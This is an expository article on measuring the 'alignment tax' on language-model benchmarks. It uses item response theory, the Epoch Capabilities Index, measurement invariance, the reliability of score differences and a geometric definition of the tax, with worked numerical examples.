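Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of psychometrics that allows examiners to compare students who took different exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability that someone with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates weak from strong students, and $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly.

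The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same loss of ability can lower a score by a lot or a little, depending on how difficult the questions are for the model. On a test of four-option questions with $a = 1$, losing one unit of ability lowers the score from 62.5% to 45.2% if the questions match the model's original ability, but only from 98.7% to 96.4% if they are four units easier. An easy benchmark can therefore make an alignment tax look much smaller than it is.

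In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a statistical model of this type to the answers of 1,000 open language models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. They then fitted a version that gave each language model one ability for science and mathematics and another for all other subjects. The two abilities were very highly correlated (0.965), but the version with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than the version with one.

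They also found that 22% of the top 50 models on MMLU overall were not in the top 50 on science and mathematics. This is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it seems, because an average of 22.4% of the top 50 also dropped out when models were ranked on random groups of subjects of the same size. These results also don't establish their claim that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts. But because about 78% of the questions are outside science and mathematics, a 4-point loss confined to those subjects would lower the overall MMLU score by only 0.9 points.

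### A loss in one skill on the Epoch index

The research group Epoch AI uses IRT to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treat a whole benchmark like a single question and ignore guessing:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

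Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common.

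Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't really capture everything a model can do, and they chose it for simplicity. A loss confined to one skill would therefore mostly disappear from the index. For small changes, and with the benchmark parameters held fixed, the method gives approximately

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\sum_b g_b\, d_b}{\sum_b g_b^2}, \qquad g_b = \alpha_b\, s_b (1 - s_b),$$

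where $s_b$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ as a fraction and $d_b$ is the change in it. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten benchmarks that all have a slope of 1, and alignment training costs it 20 points on one of them. Its capability falls by about 0.08. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year in the study, so a severe loss in one skill would look like less than two months of lost progress.

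The formula also gives little weight to benchmarks that a model has nearly mastered. A drop from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors but moves the index about a fifth as much as a drop from 50% to 45%. The current index may behave somewhat differently, because Epoch AI now combines IRT with Bayesian modeling.

The missing loss does show up in the residual, the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the score predicted from the index. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's recent models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's showed roughly the reverse. A report on an alignment tax could include the residuals of the base and aligned models alongside the index.

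The same equation offers a rough test of whether a tax is general. It implies that a change in capability shifts the log-odds of every score by $\alpha_b \Delta C$. If two kinds of training lower only general capability, the ratio of their effects should be the same on every benchmark, because the slope cancels. Huang and colleagues' results for s1.1-32B come fairly close:

| Test | Loss from DirectRefusal divided by loss from SafeChain, in points | The same in log-odds |
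|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 10.2 | 5.4 |

The damage from DirectRefusal seems to be concentrated on MATH500 when measured in points. The ratios are much closer in log-odds, and the SafeChain losses are so uncertain that one common ratio would fit all three. These results are consistent with a single fall in capability, although three reasoning tests provide little evidence about other skills. A single change in capability clearly can't explain InstructGPT's results, because its RTE score rose while its DROP score fell.

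### When training changes what a test measures

A before-and-after comparison assumes measurement invariance, which means that a base model and an aligned model with the same ability would get the same expected score. Suppose the score of each model is $\tau + \lambda\eta$, plus noise. With $B$ for the base model and $A$ for the aligned one, the expected score change is

$$s_A - s_B = \lambda_B(\eta_A - \eta_B) + (\tau_A - \tau_B) + (\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,\eta_A.$$

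Only the term with $\eta_A - \eta_B$ represents a change in ability. The other terms appear when training changes how ability translates into a score. A single pair of scores gives only the sum of these terms, so it can't separate a loss of ability from a change in measurement.

**Prompt format** is one cause. Aligned models are usually trained to use a chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and models fresh from pretraining usually aren't. A researcher can give both models plain text, which is an unfamiliar format for the aligned model, or give each model its usual format, which makes the two tests slightly different.

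Solved examples help whichever model has more trouble working out what the test requires. This was apparently the base model in Bai and colleagues' experiments, and it was InstructGPT on DROP.

Refusals lower a model's score even when the model has lost no knowledge. If a model that would otherwise score 80% refuses one question in twenty at random, it scores 76%. Some test software avoids this by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters. Kearns notes that under this method, which Hugging Face's leaderboard used for BBH, a model never fails to answer. The score then measures what the model knows but doesn't count the refusals that a user would encounter.

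A similar concern led OpenAI to leave free-response questions out of its before-and-after comparison of GPT-4's exam scores. On those questions, better instruction following could have looked like a gain in capability or hidden a loss. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing skills such as following a strict output format, and allowing retries, so that formatting mistakes don't count as failures at the task.

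With enough models, researchers could test for invariance directly. They would match base and aligned models with similar overall scores, then look for questions that one group gets wrong unusually often. Paquin and Jain ran this kind of test on families of models and found some such questions, but their main analysis compared groups of questions, which they caution doesn't show whether one ability scale is comparable across models. Even the direct test couldn't distinguish a loss of ability from alignment training that made every question harder by the same amount.

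The problem also arises outside AI. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* tests a composite that researchers use to compare companies across industries and years. The paper notes that these comparisons assume the same measurement model applies throughout. It adds that a failure of invariance in such a model doesn't automatically invalidate the published composite. How much the failure distorts the composite is a separate question.

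### Hidden and lost ability

If an aligned model scores lower, it may have lost an ability or merely stopped showing it. Several checks can help to tell these apart:

- **Change the prompt.** If solved examples or clearer instructions restore the score, the ability was still there.
- **Change the scoring.** If a more lenient scorer restores the score, as on Yuan's extraction task, only the answer format had changed.
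- **Allow several attempts.** A model that is right on 20% of independent attempts will be right at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. This works only when guessing is hard. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.
- **Retrain briefly.** If a few examples of the answer format restore a skill that a model without it would need thousands of examples to learn, the training probably hid the skill.

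The base model needs the same help in each case, since better prompts might raise its score too. If both models gain 5 points, the alignment tax hasn't shrunk.

These checks can prove that an ability survived, but not that it is gone, because a better prompt might still bring it out. Whether the difference between a hidden ability and a lost one matters also depends on the user. A developer can easily recover a hidden ability, perhaps by changing the instructions that accompany every request, but for someone who types an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer, the ability is lost in practice.

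### The reliability of a difference

The difference between two composite scores can be mostly noise even when each score is very precise. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* summarizes classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between models.

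Suppose researchers measure many models before and after alignment training. Both composites have variance $\sigma^2$ and reliability $R$, their correlation across models is $r$, and their errors are independent. The error in each composite then has variance $(1-R)\sigma^2$. For the score change $D$,

$$\text{Var}(D) = 2\sigma^2(1-r), \qquad \text{error variance of } D = 2\sigma^2(1-R),$$

so its reliability is

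$$R_D = 1 - \frac{1-R}{1-r} = \frac{R-r}{1-r}.$$

With $R = 0.95$ and $r = 0.90$, the reliability of the difference is $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. Half the variation in measured taxes is noise, even though each composite is 95% reliable. Subtraction removes most of what the two scores share, which is mainly the general factor, and keeps the errors of both. If the correlation were 0.94, the reliability of the difference would be only 0.17.

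For a single pair of models, the size of the error matters more than the reliability. If composites vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the score change has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% margin of about ±6, so when the measured tax is 4 points, the true tax could easily be zero. A reliability of 0.5 means the best estimate for one model is halfway between its own score change and the average change. If the average is −2 and one model shows −6, the best estimate is −4.

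A tax can exist even when reliability is low. If training lowered every model's score by exactly 5 points, the true changes would not vary, so the measured changes would have zero reliability. The average over many models would still show the 5-point loss clearly. Low reliability mainly undermines claims about which model or method has the larger tax.

The calculation underestimates the reliability of the difference when both models answer the same questions, because the errors they share cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

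Comparing two models' answers question by question can give a smaller margin of error than comparing their totals. Suppose a base model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the aligned model gets 680. From the totals alone, the loss is 2 percentage points, with a margin of about ±4. But if 40 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right, only those 60 questions contribute to the difference, and the margin shrinks to ±1.5. The loss is then unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected.

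The records also show which answers changed. The 40 lost answers might all be about chemistry, or might all be refusals. Two other models could have the same totals with 170 answers lost and 150 gained, which would be a much bigger change in behavior. Reynolds (2026) makes a related point in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, that stable averages can hide distinctions a later claim depends on. A hospital that uses a model for chemistry questions needs to know whether the 40 lost answers are about chemistry, and it can't learn that from a 2-point fall in the average.

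### A geometric definition of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a definition that doesn't use an average at all. A language model represents each input internally as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and that each capability has a direction too, the one in which a small shift raises its score fastest. The tax rate for capability $i$ is

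$$\tau_i = (v \cdot c_i)^2 = \cos^2 \alpha_i,$$

where $v$ is the safety direction, $c_i$ is the capability's direction, both have length 1, and $\alpha_i$ is the angle between them. If they are at right angles, the rate is 0 and training can move the model toward safety without affecting that capability. If they lie along the same line, the rate is 1.

For several capabilities together, the joint rate is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies in the space their directions span. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $K$,

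$$\tau = (K^\top v)^\top (K^\top K)^{-1} (K^\top v).$$

This equals the sum of the separate rates only if the capability directions are at right angles to one another. For two capabilities with $a = v \cdot c_1$, $b = v \cdot c_2$ and overlap $r = c_1 \cdot c_2$, it becomes

$$\tau = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2abr}{1 - r^2}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Overlap $r$ | Separate rates | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
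| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.39 |

When two capabilities overlap, part of the tax on one is also part of the tax on the other, so adding the rates counts that part twice. In the last row, the second capability has a rate of zero by itself, but including it raises the joint rate from 0.25 to 0.39, because keeping both capabilities fixed leaves fewer directions in which the model can still move toward safety. Young shows that the largest safety gain with no change in any listed capability is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, where $B$ is how far training may shift the model. Including the second capability therefore lowers that gain from 87% to 78% of $B$.

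Like a composite score, the joint rate depends on which capabilities are included. Adding a capability to Young's list can raise the joint rate but never lower it, whereas adding an unaffected benchmark to an average makes the measured tax smaller.

The definition avoids some problems of composite scores. It needs no weights, and rescaling a capability's score doesn't affect the result, because rescaling changes how fast the score rises but not the direction in which it rises fastest. Log-odds and raw accuracy therefore give the same rate. A different benchmark for the same capability could still give a different direction.

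But squaring removes the sign. Directions at 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, although a shift straight toward safety would raise the capability at 60° and lower it at 120°. Young says a rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's own equations, that is true only if the directions are opposite. If they coincide, safety and capability rise together. The rate therefore measures how closely the two are linked, and telling a tax from a gain also requires the sign of $v \cdot c_i$.

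Young also predicts how the rate should change with model size. Some overlap may arise only because a small model has to fit many features into limited space, and this overlap should shrink as models grow. Other overlap may be inherent in the task. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both require understanding what the reader believes. Measuring the rates in models of several sizes would show which capabilities have which kind of overlap.

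So far this is a theory, and Young reports no measurements. It assumes that models represent safety and capabilities as straight directions and that training shifts them only slightly. Larger changes could rotate the directions. The theory also describes average behavior, so it doesn't cover how a model responds to someone trying to defeat its safety training. A direct test would be to compute the rates and their signs before alignment training, then check whether they predict which benchmark scores fall.
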